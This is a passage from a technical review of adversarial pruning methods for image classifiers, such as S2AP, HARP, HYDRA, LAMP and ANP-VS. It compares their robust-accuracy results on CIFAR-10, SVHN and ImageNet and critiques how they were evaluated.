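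Piras and colleagues measured stability by the normalised Hamming distance between each later mask and the first one, which is the fraction of positions where the two differ. S2AP lowered this distance on ResNet-18 and the WideResNet, starting right after the five ordinary passes. On VGG-16, the original methods often stayed closer to their first mask, particularly at lower sparsity. The measure is also flawed because HYDRA's search begins at the magnitude mask and improves by moving away from it, so a search that learned nothing would get a perfect stability score. Comparing each mask with the one just before it would better test whether weights near the cut-off keep swapping places.

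Theory also gives only partial support for seeking flatness. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) proved that flatness in a network's weights implies robustness close to an input but not further away. They found that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong. Wu and colleagues had already found that the flattest of their adversarially trained networks wasn't the most robust, because its training had stopped too early.

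### Robust accuracy after fine-tuning

The most favourable results are on ImageNet. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation over repeated runs, for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a WideResNet-28-4 on the two smaller datasets.

| Dataset and sparsity | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 80% | 33.0 ± 0.4 | 34.6 ± 0.8 | 29.7 ± 0.5 | 31.1 ± 0.4 |
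| ImageNet, 90% | 24.1 ± 0.7 | 25.6 ± 0.6 | 20.1 ± 0.3 | 24.2 ± 1.2 |
| ImageNet, 95% | 21.1 ± 0.3 | 22.1 ± 0.3 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 17.9 ± 0.8 |
| ImageNet, 99% | 12.9 ± 0.4 | 15.8 ± 0.8 | 11.4 ± 0.2 | 12.7 ± 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 50.1 ± 0.7 | 51.3 ± 0.7 | 50.2 ± 0.7 | 50.8 ± 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 50.5 ± 0.5 | 51.8 ± 0.7 | 50.2 ± 0.4 | 50.4 ± 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 95% | 50.6 ± 0.8 | 51.0 ± 0.6 | 49.2 ± 0.2 | 49.4 ± 0.8 |
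| CIFAR-10, 99% | 44.7 ± 0.8 | 44.9 ± 0.3 | 42.3 ± 0.6 | 42.0 ± 0.6 |
| SVHN, 80% | 36.7 ± 1.0 | 43.5 ± 0.6 | 43.0 ± 0.8 | 44.6 ± 1.1 |
| SVHN, 90% | 34.7 ± 0.9 | 31.0 ± 0.8 | 36.3 ± 0.4 | 38.3 ± 1.1 |
| SVHN, 95% | 31.7 ± 0.8 | 33.2 ± 0.7 | 44.0 ± 0.7 | 38.9 ± 1.0 |
| SVHN, 99% | 30.1 ± 0.8 | 36.3 ± 1.1 | 31.2 ± 0.5 | 42.4 ± 1.1 |

All eight ImageNet gains are larger than the standard deviations. With HARP at 99 per cent sparsity, S2AP also raised clean accuracy from 28.7 to 34.2 per cent. On CIFAR-10, six of the eight differences for the WideResNet are within one standard deviation, and one of those six is a small loss, although Piras and colleagues write that S2AP does better at every sparsity level. ResNet-18 and VGG-16 mostly gained about a point or less. For example, HARP on ResNet-18 at 95 per cent sparsity went from 48.3 to 49.5 per cent.

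On SVHN the WideResNet's results are erratic, as they were for plain HYDRA. S2AP lowered HARP's robust accuracy by 3.7 points at 90 per cent sparsity and HYDRA's by 5.1 points at 95 per cent, but it raised HYDRA's by 11.2 points at 99 per cent. In that last case clean accuracy fell from 93.1 to 85.8 per cent, so part of the gain comes from trading clean accuracy for robust accuracy.

### How much of the gain comes from the mask

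These comparisons change both the mask search and the fine-tuning. After an S2AP search, Piras and colleagues fine-tune with Wu and colleagues' adversarial weight perturbation, whereas the baseline methods use ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. Weight perturbation also improves unpruned networks. On a large WideResNet for CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.6 to 54.0 per cent with standard adversarial training and from 53.1 to 56.2 per cent with TRADES. Most of S2AP's gains are no larger than these.

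The accuracy of the masked network before fine-tuning is the cleaner evidence. Piras and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and the next table compares some of these accuracies with the final ones.

| Network, dataset, method and sparsity | Before: original | Before: S2AP | After: original | After: S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, HARP, 95% | 49.0 | 48.4 | 48.3 | 49.5 |
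| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, HARP, 99% | 24.2 | 36.4 | 41.4 | 42.0 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, HYDRA, 99% | 20.5 | 29.7 | 33.2 | 34.1 |
| WideResNet, SVHN, HARP, 90% | 45.9 | 46.3 | 34.7 | 31.0 |
| WideResNet, SVHN, HYDRA, 99% | 40.6 | 38.8 | 31.2 | 42.4 |

For HARP on ResNet-18 at 95 per cent sparsity, the S2AP mask was slightly worse than the original mask before fine-tuning, so the final gain of 1.2 points must come mostly from fine-tuning. The 11-point gain on SVHN must also come mostly from fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered HYDRA's robust accuracy there from 40.6 to 31.2 per cent, and fine-tuning with weight perturbation avoided this drop.

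The likely cause is robust overfitting, in which longer adversarial training keeps improving accuracy on attacked training images while robust accuracy on test images falls. Wu and colleagues saw it on SVHN, where the robust accuracy of a dense ResNet-18 under PGD peaked at 53.4 per cent but fell to 44.5 per cent by the end of training. With weight perturbation, it peaked at 59.1 per cent and ended at 55.9 per cent. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the benefit of weight perturbation mainly to suppressing this overfitting.

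The masks do seem to be better on average. Before fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, S2AP was ahead in 21 of 24 comparisons, with a median gain of 0.7 points. If S2AP made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 7,000 tries, but this figure overstates the evidence because the comparisons share dense networks and Piras and colleagues chose γ by the robustness of the masks it produced. On SVHN, S2AP was ahead in 18 of 24. Searches on randomly initialised networks, as in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, involve no fine-tuning, and there too the gains on ResNet-18 and the WideResNet were frequent but mostly below one point.

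The largest improvements in the mask came on VGG-16 at 99 per cent sparsity, where S2AP gained 12 points with HARP and 9 with HYDRA. Fine-tuning then reduced both gains to less than a point, so a better mask is most useful to someone who can't fine-tune. The benefit on ImageNet is uncertain because Piras and colleagues reported no accuracies before fine-tuning, and the search used perturbed scores for only five passes. Fine-tuning the original HARP and HYDRA masks with weight perturbation would show how much S2AP's masks contribute.

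Piras and colleagues also tried perturbing the weights instead of the scores during the mask search. On ResNet-18, perturbing the scores gave masks that were 1.5 to 2.9 points more robust than perturbing the weights did. But the masks from perturbed weights were worse than those from the unmodified searches at all four sparsities and with both methods, so most of the difference comes from harm done by perturbing the weights. This may be because the weights are frozen during the search, so the network can't adapt to the perturbation as it does in normal training.

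S2AP has also been tested less thoroughly outside the main setting, but it mostly helped there too. When HARP and HYDRA removed whole channels on CIFAR-10, adding S2AP raised robust accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.5 points. It also usually raised clean accuracy slightly when Piras and colleagues pruned ordinary networks without any attacks.

### Vision transformers

Piras and colleagues describe their vision transformer experiment as the first in adversarial pruning. They used only HYDRA, because HARP's way of setting layer-wise sparsity doesn't carry over directly to this architecture. On CIFAR-10, S2AP raised robust accuracy from 26.5 to 27.9 per cent at 20 per cent sparsity, from 25.3 to 26.3 at 40 per cent, and from 24.7 to 25.9 at the highest level. They give that level as 50 per cent sparsity in the results but as 60 in the description of the experiment.

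These gains have the same problem as the others, because fine-tuning changed along with the mask. There are also no standard deviations to compare them with. The transformer was much less robust than ResNet-18, which had 47.6 per cent robust accuracy after HYDRA removed 80 per cent of its weights, so a stronger starting network would make a better test. Ordinary compression does not replace a robust objective for vision transformers, since *Pruned but Not Protected* reports that pruning and other compression methods leave them at least as vulnerable to attack as before.

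### Random noise and larger perturbations

Two methods from 2026 use related ideas against changes that no attacker has chosen. The closer one is C-SAM, which He and Chen (2026), in *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization*, designed for changes such as a different facial expression. During the search, its mask entries can take any value between 0 and 1 and multiply the frozen weights directly, so the loss really does vary smoothly with the mask. C-SAM adds random noise to the mask twice and penalises the difference between the two sets of predictions:

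$$L_{\text{stab}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|p_{C_m}(x) - p_{C_n}(x)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Here p gives the class probabilities, and C_m and C_n are the two noisy masks. Noise of up to 0.5 in either direction worked best, which is far larger than S2AP's perturbations. Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast for weights, where random perturbations had to be over a hundred times larger than worst-case ones to flatten the loss as much.

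On a face dataset at 50 per cent sparsity, removing the stability penalty lowered C-SAM's certified accuracy from 74 to 68 per cent, a difference of six images out of the 100 tested. The certificate is statistical and covers changes in facial expression, which have little to do with resistance to small pixel attacks. On the same test, a dense network scored between 50 and 71 per cent with ordinary training and at most 14 per cent with adversarial training.

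Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, perturb the weights while gradually pruning them. If the limit on the total perturbation is fixed, the average change per original weight shrinks as pruning proceeds, roughly in proportion to the square root of the fraction of weights kept. They therefore divide the limit by that square root, which makes it about three times larger at 90 per cent sparsity. The method improved accuracy on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions at 80 and 90 per cent sparsity. S2AP's mask search needs this kind of correction less, because removed weights keep their scores and the perturbation can still change those scores.

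## Deciding how much to remove from each layer

Magnitude pruning, ADMM and HYDRA all began with uniform sparsity, which removes the same fraction of every layer. This is simple, but layers differ greatly in size, and a small one can lose connections that the whole network depends on. HARP learns how much to remove from each layer while it learns which weights to remove. On CIFAR-10, fixed rules that need little compute give much of the same benefit, but on ImageNet they have made results worse.

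### How uniform sparsity starves small layers

The first layer of the VGG-16 used for CIFAR-10 has 64 filters, each covering a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, for a total of 1,728 weights. The largest layers have 2.36 million weights each. At 99 per cent uniform sparsity the first layer keeps 17 weights, and at 99.9 per cent it keeps about two. A filter with no weights gives the same output for every image, so at 99.9 per cent at least 62 of the 64 filters are useless, and later layers cannot recover what they would have passed on. Keeping the whole first layer would use only about 1 per cent of the weights allowed at 99 per cent sparsity, and 11 per cent of those allowed at 99.9 per cent.

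BCS-P, introduced in *Training Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Bayesian Connectivity Sampling* (2021), prunes during training and can give layers different sparsities. But when Zhao and Wressnegger ran it on VGG-16 at 99.9 per cent sparsity, it pruned the layers almost uniformly. The first layer kept 2 of its 1,728 weights, and the network scored 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing. When they started BCS-P from layer-wise sparsities chosen by a better rule, robust accuracy under PGD rose to 30.3 per cent. That change affected every layer, so it doesn't prove that the first layer alone caused the failure. HYDRA with uniform sparsity also leaves about two weights in the first layer, and it still reached 20.6 per cent.

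Pruning one layer too heavily can also make weights in other layers useless. *Connectivity Matters* points out that a kept weight does nothing if pruning has cut every path from the input to it, or every path from it to the output. The effect can be negligible when a network keeps at least 1% of its weights, but it grows when the network keeps fewer. A network's effective sparsity, which counts these disconnected weights as removed, can therefore be higher than its nominal sparsity.

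The simplest fix is to leave the first layer unpruned. *Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019) did this whenever it used uniform sparsity on ordinary networks, because pruning that layer hurts accuracy disproportionately and barely shrinks the network. Choosing a good sparsity for every layer is much harder. *Double-Scoring* (2026), which looks for good subnetworks in untrained networks, counts more than 18 million ways to divide the kept weights among the layers of a three-layer network with only 950 weights.

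### Two fixed rules, ERK and LAMP

The Erdős–Rényi kernel rule (ERK), which Evci and colleagues adapted from earlier work, uses nothing but the shape of each layer. For a layer with n_in input channels, n_out filters and a kernel of width w and height h, the fraction of weights kept is proportional to:

$$\frac{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}} + w + h}{n_{\text{in}} \cdot n_{\text{out}} \cdot w \cdot h}$$

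The denominator is the number of weights in the layer, so the number of weights kept grows with the sum of the dimensions instead of their product. Each of the largest layers in VGG-16 has 1,365 times as many weights as the first layer but keeps only about 14 times as many under ERK. If the formula gives a layer more weights than it has, the layer stays dense.

Layer-adaptive magnitude-based pruning (LAMP) also looks at the trained weights. Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning*, began with an upper bound on how far the network's output can move, over all inputs of limited size, when pruning changes one layer. The bound is the size of the removed part divided by the size of the layer, times a factor that is the same for every layer. To turn this into a score, LAMP sorts the weights W of a layer from smallest to largest and divides the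 square of each by the sum of squares of that weight and all the larger ones:

$$\text{score}(u) = \frac{W[u]^2}{\sum_{v \ge u} W[v]^2}$$

It then removes the lowest-scoring weights across the whole network. Within a layer, this is ordinary magnitude pruning because a larger weight always scores higher, but the result can be very different when weights from different layers are compared. Suppose one layer has the four weights from the earlier examples, another has two very small weights, and the network can keep three of the six.

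| Weight | Layer | LAMP score | Kept by one magnitude threshold | Kept by LAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| −0.4 | A | 0.16 | yes | no |
| 0.3 | A | 0.08 | yes | no |
| 0.1 | A | 0.01 | no | no |
| 0.05 | B | 1.00 | no | yes |
| 0.04 | B | 0.39 | no | yes |

A single magnitude threshold deletes layer B and disconnects the network. LAMP can't delete a whole layer, because the largest weight in every layer always scores 1. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by a constant doesn't change their scores, so LAMP doesn't penalise a layer whose weights are all small.

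Lee and colleagues tested both rules on ordinary networks. With 1.44 per cent of the weights left in an EfficientNet-B0, a compact modern architecture, LAMP gave 88.1 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ERK gave 77.8 per cent. On a VGG-16 with 3.52 per cent of its weights left, LAMP kept about 79 per cent of the first layer and 62 per cent of the last, while ERK kept every weight in both layers. Neither rule involves an attack, but LAMP's bound covers every input of limited size, including perturbed images. This may partly explain why LAMP carries over to robust networks, although the bound is too loose to guarantee much.

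### Heracles: searching for the fractions

*Non-Uniform Adversarially Robust Pruning* (Zhao, Königl and Wressnegger, 2022) introduced Heracles, HARP's predecessor, which uses a reinforcement-learning agent to find the layer-wise fractions by trial and error. The agent goes through the network one layer at a time. For each layer, it receives details such as the layer's shape, its number of weights and how much pruning has already removed, and outputs the fraction to keep. A control step lowers this fraction if it would put the overall pruning target out of reach. Magnitude pruning then removes the weights, and the agent's reward is the pruned network's clean accuracy plus its accuracy under ten-step PGD, measured on a tenth of the training images. After 100 random trials and 300 guided ones, HYDRA or ADMM uses the best set of fractions and selects the weights by its own method.

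Using Heracles to set the fraction kept in each layer brought large gains for channel pruning but small ones for pruning single weights. When HYDRA kept a tenth of the channels in every layer of a VGG-16, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10 per cent, but with Heracles's fractions it reached 38.7 per cent under PGD. At 99 per cent sparsity for single weights, Heracles raised HYDRA's robust accuracy from 39.4 to 41.4 per cent on VGG-16 and from 43.4 to 44.4 per cent on ResNet-18. ADMM gained half a point of robust accuracy on ResNet-18 but lost four points of clean accuracy.

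Zhao and colleagues explained the small gains by saying that the best fractions for weight pruning are often close to uniform. Later results contradict this at 99 per cent sparsity, where LAMP's fractions improved HYDRA on ResNet-18 by more than four points. Zhao and colleagues also observed that the agent explored poorly at this sparsity, which is a better explanation. The agent receives its reward before any fine-tuning, when a network cut to 1 per cent of its weights by magnitude pruning is probably close to guessing. Guessing among ten classes gives 0.1 for each accuracy, so most trials must have received similarly low rewards. The search was also slow, taking 4.6 times as long for weights as for channels.

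### How HARP learns a quota for each layer

HARP replaces the trial and error with gradient descent. Every layer l gets one extra trainable number, its quota r_l, and every weight gets an importance score as in HYDRA. A sigmoid squeezed into the allowed range turns the quota into a_l, the fraction of the layer to keep:

$$a_l = a_{\min} + (1-a_{\min})\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-r_l}}$$

The quota can take any value, but the fraction kept always stays between a_min and 1. Zhao and Wressnegger set a_min to a tenth of the overall target a_t. For 99 per cent sparsity, a_t is 0.01 and a_min is 0.001. A quota of 0 then keeps half of the layer, −2.21 keeps 10 per cent, and −4.70 keeps 1 per cent. The mask keeps the top-scoring fraction a_l of each layer.

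The minimum is meant to stop the search from deleting a layer. It gives the smallest layers little protection, because at 99.9 per cent sparsity a tenth of the target comes to 0.17 of a weight in VGG-16's first layer. What protects such layers is the way the loss treats their size. If K is the number of weights kept and p the total, HARP minimises the robust loss R plus a penalty for exceeding the target:

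$$\min_{r,\,s}\; R(\theta \odot M) + \gamma\,\max\left(\frac{K}{a_t\,p} - 1,\; 0\right)$$

Suppose the target is to keep 1 per cent and the network currently keeps 3 per cent. Before multiplying by γ, the penalty is 0.03/0.01 − 1 = 2. If the network kept 10 per cent, the penalty would be 9. At 1 per cent or below it is 0, so removing more than the target requires does not lower HARP's penalty further.

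Neither the ranking of scores nor the count K has a useful gradient, so HARP uses the straight-through estimator for both scores and quotas. A score gets the same gradient from the robust loss as in HYDRA, the loss gradient times the weight. For a quota, HARP adds these products up over the layer and multiplies the total by the slope of the squeezed sigmoid. While the network is above its target, the full gradient of a quota works out as:

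$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_l} = \frac{\partial a_l}{\partial r_l}\left(\sum_{i \in l}\theta_i\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial \tilde\theta_i} \;+\; \gamma\,\frac{p_l}{a_t\,p}\right)$$

Here L is the whole loss, θ̃ᵢ is the masked value of weight i, and p_l is the number of weights in layer l. A negative sum indicates that keeping more of the layer would lower the robust loss, so the quota rises. The sum is a rough signal because it includes every weight in the layer, while a higher quota restores only those just below the cut-off.

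The last term always pushes the quota down, in proportion to the layer's size. With γ at 0.1 and a target of 1 per cent, restoring the entire first layer of VGG-16 would add 0.0011 to the loss, and restoring one of the largest layers would add 1.54. A small layer therefore keeps its weights if they help even slightly, while a large layer keeps them only if they help enough to offset the larger penalty.

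The weight γ controls when this pressure takes effect. In Zhao and Wressnegger's example, which prunes a VGG-16 to 99 per cent sparsity, the search starts by keeping 10 per cent of every layer. γ starts low, so the search mostly improves robustness. HARP then raises γ in steps until the network reaches its target, here at γ = 0.11, and the robust loss rises as the network shrinks. After that, γ stays fixed and the search goes back to lowering the robust loss at the smaller size. Steps of 0.01 worked well on the small datasets. When they pruned a VGG-16 to 99.9 per cent sparsity, the network never reached the target with steps of 0.001, and steps of 1 limited its accuracy.

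The search takes 20 passes through the data on CIFAR-10, the same as HYDRA's, followed by 100 passes of fine-tuning. Starting the quotas from ERK's or LAMP's fractions instead of uniform ones changed the final robust accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The finished VGG-16 keeps more of its front and back layers than LAMP would, and less of the middle.

### Quotas or scores

HARP differs from magnitude pruning in how much it removes from each layer and which weights it removes. Zhao and Wressnegger tested these two changes separately on CIFAR-10. "Quotas only" learns how much to remove from each layer but ranks the weights by magnitude, while "scores only" learns the ranking but removes the same fraction of weights from every layer. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-10. It omits ResNet-18 with TRADES and MART because the published results for 99.9 per cent sparsity repeat those for 99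 per cent, evidently by mistake.

| Network and training | Sparsity | Quotas only | Scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, PGD | 99% | 46.74 | 39.80 | 48.71 |
| VGG-16, TRADES | 99% | 44.52 | 41.79 | 48.01 |
| VGG-16, MART | 99% | 48.64 | 41.46 | 51.09 |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 99% | 46.64 | 43.69 | 50.36 |
| VGG-16, PGD | 99.9% | 28.02 | 34.03 | 37.36 |
| VGG-16, TRADES | 99.9% | 26.95 | 31.51 | 34.64 |
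| VGG-16, MART | 99.9% | 30.68 | 36.29 | 39.39 |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 99.9% | 27.54 | 35.92 | 39.39 |

At 99 per cent sparsity, learning how much to remove from each layer helps more than learning which weights to remove. On the PGD-trained VGG-16, learning the layer quotas gains nine points when the weight scores are already learned, while learning the scores gains only two when the quotas are already learned. At 99.9 per cent sparsity, learning the scores helps more.

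The reversal is doubtful, though. Learning scores at uniform sparsity is essentially what HYDRA does, and at 99 per cent sparsity their results differ by at most about two points. But at 99.9 per cent, the same paper reports HYDRA at 20.6 per cent on the PGD-trained VGG-16 and 26.3 on ResNet-18, far below the 34.0 and 35.9 in the "scores only" column. Zhao and Wressnegger don't explain the difference. If HYDRA's own results are the right comparison, learned quotas also do better at 99.9 per cent, though only by about a point on ResNet-18.

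A more practical comparison is to give the older methods better layer fractions and change nothing else. The next table again shows accuracy under PGD-10 for PGD-trained networks.

| Network and sparsity | Method | Uniform | ERK | LAMP | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 99% | ADMM | 42.31 | 48.38 | 48.28 | 50.36 |
| | HYDRA | 45.84 | 49.17 | 50.07 | |
| VGG-16, 99% | ADMM | 37.54 | 43.30 | 46.39 | 48.71 |
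| | HYDRA | 41.47 | 45.05 | 47.96 | |
| ResNet-18, 99.9% | ADMM | 20.62 | 33.06 | 34.05 | 39.39 |
| | HYDRA | 26.33 | 35.09 | 35.91 | |
| VGG-16, 99.9% | ADMM | 17.46 | 29.11 | 32.39 | 37.36 |
| | HYDRA | 20.58 | 34.32 | 36.01 | |

On ResNet-18 at 99 per cent sparsity, LAMP raises ADMM from 42.31 to 48.28 per cent, closing three-quarters of the gap to HARP. HYDRA with LAMP is within 0.3 points of HARP, a negligible difference given that HYDRA's repeated runs varied by more than a point. LAMP also narrows the gap between ADMM and HYDRA from 3.5 points to 1.8. Much of the apparent benefit of a better criterion for choosing weights therefore came from how well each criterion tolerated badly chosen layer sparsities.

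HARP's own contribution is clearer at 99.9 per cent sparsity. On ResNet-18 it beats HYDRA with LAMP by 3.5 points of robust accuracy and 6.9 points of clean accuracy, though on VGG-16 by only 1.4 and 1.2. At this sparsity, LAMP also greatly improved HYDRA on networks trained without adversarial examples. This fits the idea that extreme pruning can leave some layers with too few weights whether or not the network is adversarially trained.

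### Magnitude pruning with better fractions

If the layer fractions matter this much, plain magnitude pruning should benefit from them too. Piras and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 for their benchmark. Only HARP and FlyingBird, a method that prunes during training, had kept more than 40 per cent robust accuracy at 99 per cent sparsity, and both optimise the sparsity of each layer. Because these two methods also differ from the others in many other ways, Piras and colleagues tested layer sparsity separately by combining magnitude pruning with LAMP, which adds almost no computation. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

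| Network | Sparsity | Magnitude pruning | Magnitude pruning with LAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 39.69 | 42.19 |
| ResNet-18 | 95% | 37.57 | 39.94 |
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 30.04 | 36.98 |
| VGG-16 | 90% | 35.54 | 40.12 |
| VGG-16 | 95% | 32.47 | 37.81 |
| VGG-16 | 99% | 27.52 | 33.07 |

Magnitude pruning with LAMP beats five of the ten specialised methods in the benchmark on each network at 99 per cent sparsity. It beats ADMM on VGG-16 and comes within a quarter of a point of it on ResNet-18. The comparison slightly overstates its advantage, because Piras and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published results of two of the methods it beats. Still, a complicated criterion that loses to this baseline is hard to justify, and few papers on adversarial pruning compare their criterion with magnitude pruning.

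HARP scored 45.5 per cent on ResNet-18 in the same benchmark. LAMP closes less than half of the gap between magnitude pruning and HARP, so the rest of HARP is still needed. LAMP closed a larger share of the gap between magnitude pruning and ADMM. Part of the remaining gap to HARP may come from training, because the methods started from different dense networks and HARP's was the most robust of those that Piras and colleagues list.

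### Where the fixed rules fail

Zhao and Wressnegger pruned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, measured its accuracy under PGD, and found that ERK and LAMP made HYDRA worse. The dense network scored 32.82 per cent.

| Sparsity | HYDRA, uniform | HYDRA with ERK | HYDRA with LAMP | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23.25 | 20.95 | 20.72 | 27.10 |
| 99% | 12.35 | 10.57 | 9.71 | 14.67 |

The ranking was the same under AutoAttack. At 99 per cent sparsity, using LAMP lowered HYDRA's accuracy under this attack from 10.0 to 7.8 per cent. Clean accuracy also fell, by 3.5 to 5.3 points. Heracles had made no difference to HYDRA's weight pruning on this network at 90 per cent sparsity.

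A likely reason is the size of the last layer. On CIFAR-10, the last layer of a ResNet-18 separates ten classes and has only 5,120 weights, so ERK keeps all of them. The last layer of ResNet-50 separates a thousand classes and has about two million weights. ERK's formula treats it like any other large layer and, at 99 per cent overall sparsity, keeps about 0.7 per cent of its weights, fewer than uniform pruning would. At extreme sparsity, LAMP tends to keep a similar number of weights in every layer, so a large output layer also keeps only a small share of its weights. HARP, whose quotas respond to the robust loss, kept more of the early layers and the last layer than either rule did.

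## Removing the features and weights that attacks exploit

HYDRA and HARP learn importance scores by gradient descent on the robust loss. Other methods prune according to direct measurements of how much an attack disturbs each part of the network, or how sensitive the adversarial loss is to that part. Many are based on the assumption that attacks work through a minority of fragile features, and that removing these would make the network both smaller and harder to fool. Of the two main methods, ANP-VS is meant to remove the features that attacks disturb most, whereas MAD keeps the weights to which the adversarial loss seems most sensitive.

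### ANP-VS: measuring how far features move

A perturbation can change a prediction only if its effect gets through every layer. Some features amplify it on the way and others hardly react. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, therefore define the vulnerability of feature k in layer l as the average distance between its value z on a clean image and its value z̃ on the attacked version:

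$$v_{lk} = \mathbb{E}\,|z_{lk} - \tilde z_{lk}|$$

If a feature changes from 0.8 to 0.6 on one image and from 0.3 to 0.4 on another, its vulnerability is the average change, 0.15. The network's vulnerability V is the average of these values over the features in each layer, and then over the layers before the final class scores.

ANP-VS starts from an ordinary pretrained network and trains the weights and the mask together. For each batch, it runs PGD against the masked network and then updates the weights to lower this loss:

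$$\min_{\theta}\; J(\theta \odot m) + \lambda V$$

J is the usual loss on clean and perturbed images, and the second term, vulnerability suppression, penalises features for moving under attack.

The mask has one entry per neuron or filter, and during training each entry is random. Filter k has a probability πₖ of staying in the network, which is itself drawn from a learned distribution. A sampled entry is close to 0 or 1 but can take values in between, so gradients can pass through it:

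$$m_k = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_k}{1-\pi_k} + \ln\frac{u}{1-u}\right)\right)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, u is a random number between 0 and 1, and a small temperature τ pushes the result towards either end. With πₖ = 0.01, the entry exceeds one half only once in a hundred draws. ANP-VS learns the distribution q of the masks and probabilities by minimising the adversarial loss plus a penalty for straying from a prior p that favours removal:

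$$\min_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[L(\theta \odot m,\, \tilde x,\, y)\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

A filter survives if it lowers the adversarial loss by enough to outweigh the penalty, and a larger β gives a sparser network. ANP-VS finally removes the filters whose expected probability of staying is below 0.001. (The paper prints "drop probability" here, which would remove the wrong filters.)

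Madaan and colleagues describe this as pruning the vulnerable features, but the loss for the mask doesn't contain v, so vulnerability affects only the training of the weights. A later method, *Distortion diminishing with vulnerability filters pruning*, follows the idea more literally by computing each filter's distortion and removing those with the most.

### Whether lower vulnerability explains the gains

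Madaan and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and tested them with 40 steps and random restarts. The perturbation budget was 0.03, slightly below 8/255. The transfer column gives accuracy on images perturbed using a different network.

| Network | Clean | PGD | Transfer | Vulnerability | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.8 | 13.8 | 41.7 | 0.077 | 0% |
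| Bayesian pruning without attacks | 92.9 | 14.3 | 42.9 | 0.037 | 76% |
| Adversarial training | 87.5 | 49.9 | 63.7 | 0.050 | 0% |
| Adversarial training from a pretrained network | 87.5 | 52.3 | 66.1 | 0.041 | 0% |
| Adversarial training with random weights | 86.7 | 51.9 | 64.9 | 0.267 | 0% |
| ADMM | 78.2 | 47.4 | 62.2 | 0.034 | 75% |
| ANP-VS | 88.2 | 56.2 | 71.4 | 0.019 | 77% |

ANP-VS has 6.4 points more robust accuracy than adversarial training, and it removes whole filters, so the network needs less than half the computation. The gain falls to 4.0 points against adversarial training from a pretrained network, which is the fairest baseline because ANP-VS has the same starting point. On CIFAR-100, ANP-VS raised robust accuracy from 19.1 to 22.4 per cent at 67 per cent sparsity. Clean and robust accuracy both declined on the two CIFAR datasets beyond about 80 per cent sparsity, so these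 results don't extend to the extreme sparsities that HARP can reach.

Vulnerability is a poor predictor of robustness in this table. Bayesian pruning without attacks gives a lower vulnerability than adversarial training, but its robust accuracy is 36 points lower. The network with random weights has five times the vulnerability of ordinary adversarial training, but its robust accuracy is two points higher.

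One reason is that an attack can't change a removed feature, so that feature counts as zero and lowers the average whatever happens to the remaining features. Another is that the measure depends on scale. In a network whose units output either zero or their weighted sum, halving a layer's outputs and doubling the next layer's weights halves the first layer's measured vulnerability but leaves every prediction unchanged, with or without an attack. Training can therefore lower V without making the network harder to fool.

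The ablation experiments also suggest that vulnerability explains little of the gain in robust accuracy. Adding only the suppression term to adversarial training cut vulnerability from 0.050 to 0.024 and raised robust accuracy by 1.7 points. Learning only the mask cut vulnerability to 0.022 but raised robust accuracy by 5.8 points. Adding the suppression term to the mask gained only another 0.6 points, less than the standard deviation of the runs without the term. Most of the benefit thus comes from choosing filters by the adversarial loss, the same principle as in HYDRA.

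Madaan and colleagues also learned a mask without attacks, froze it, and then trained the network adversarially. The resulting network was only marginally more robust than the dense network and had lower clean accuracy. This experiment comes close to separating the effect of HYDRA's mask search from that of its robust loss, and the result suggests that the robust loss matters more. The comparison is imperfect because ANP-VS also trains the weights alongside the mask. The pruning framework matters too. A version of ANP-VS that replaced the random mask with an information bottleneck, which penalises redundant information passing between layers, scored 53.4 per cent, only about a point above the pretrained baseline.

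It is unknown how much of the gain would survive a stronger attack. Madaan and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps, and the robust accuracy of ANP-VS stayed at 56.2 per cent, which they took as evidence of reliable robustness. But the accuracy of the ordinary, undefended network also levelled off, at 13.7 per cent. In the PwoA experiments, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of networks trained only on clean images to zero. PGD may have stalled in the tests by Madaan and colleagues because the networks were very confident, which is the weakness AutoAttack was designed to fix. Attacks transferred from another network were less effective against ANP-VS than direct ones, and its loss surface looked smooth. Both observations favour ANP-VS, but neither replaces a test with AutoAttack, which Madaan and colleagues didn't run.

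### MAD: estimating the effect on the adversarial loss

MAD builds on Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990 that uses second derivatives. If pruning changes the weights w by Δw, a second-order Taylor expansion predicts this change in the loss:

$$L(w+\Delta w) - L(w) \approx g^{\top}\Delta w + \frac{1}{2}\,\Delta w^{\top} H\,\Delta w$$

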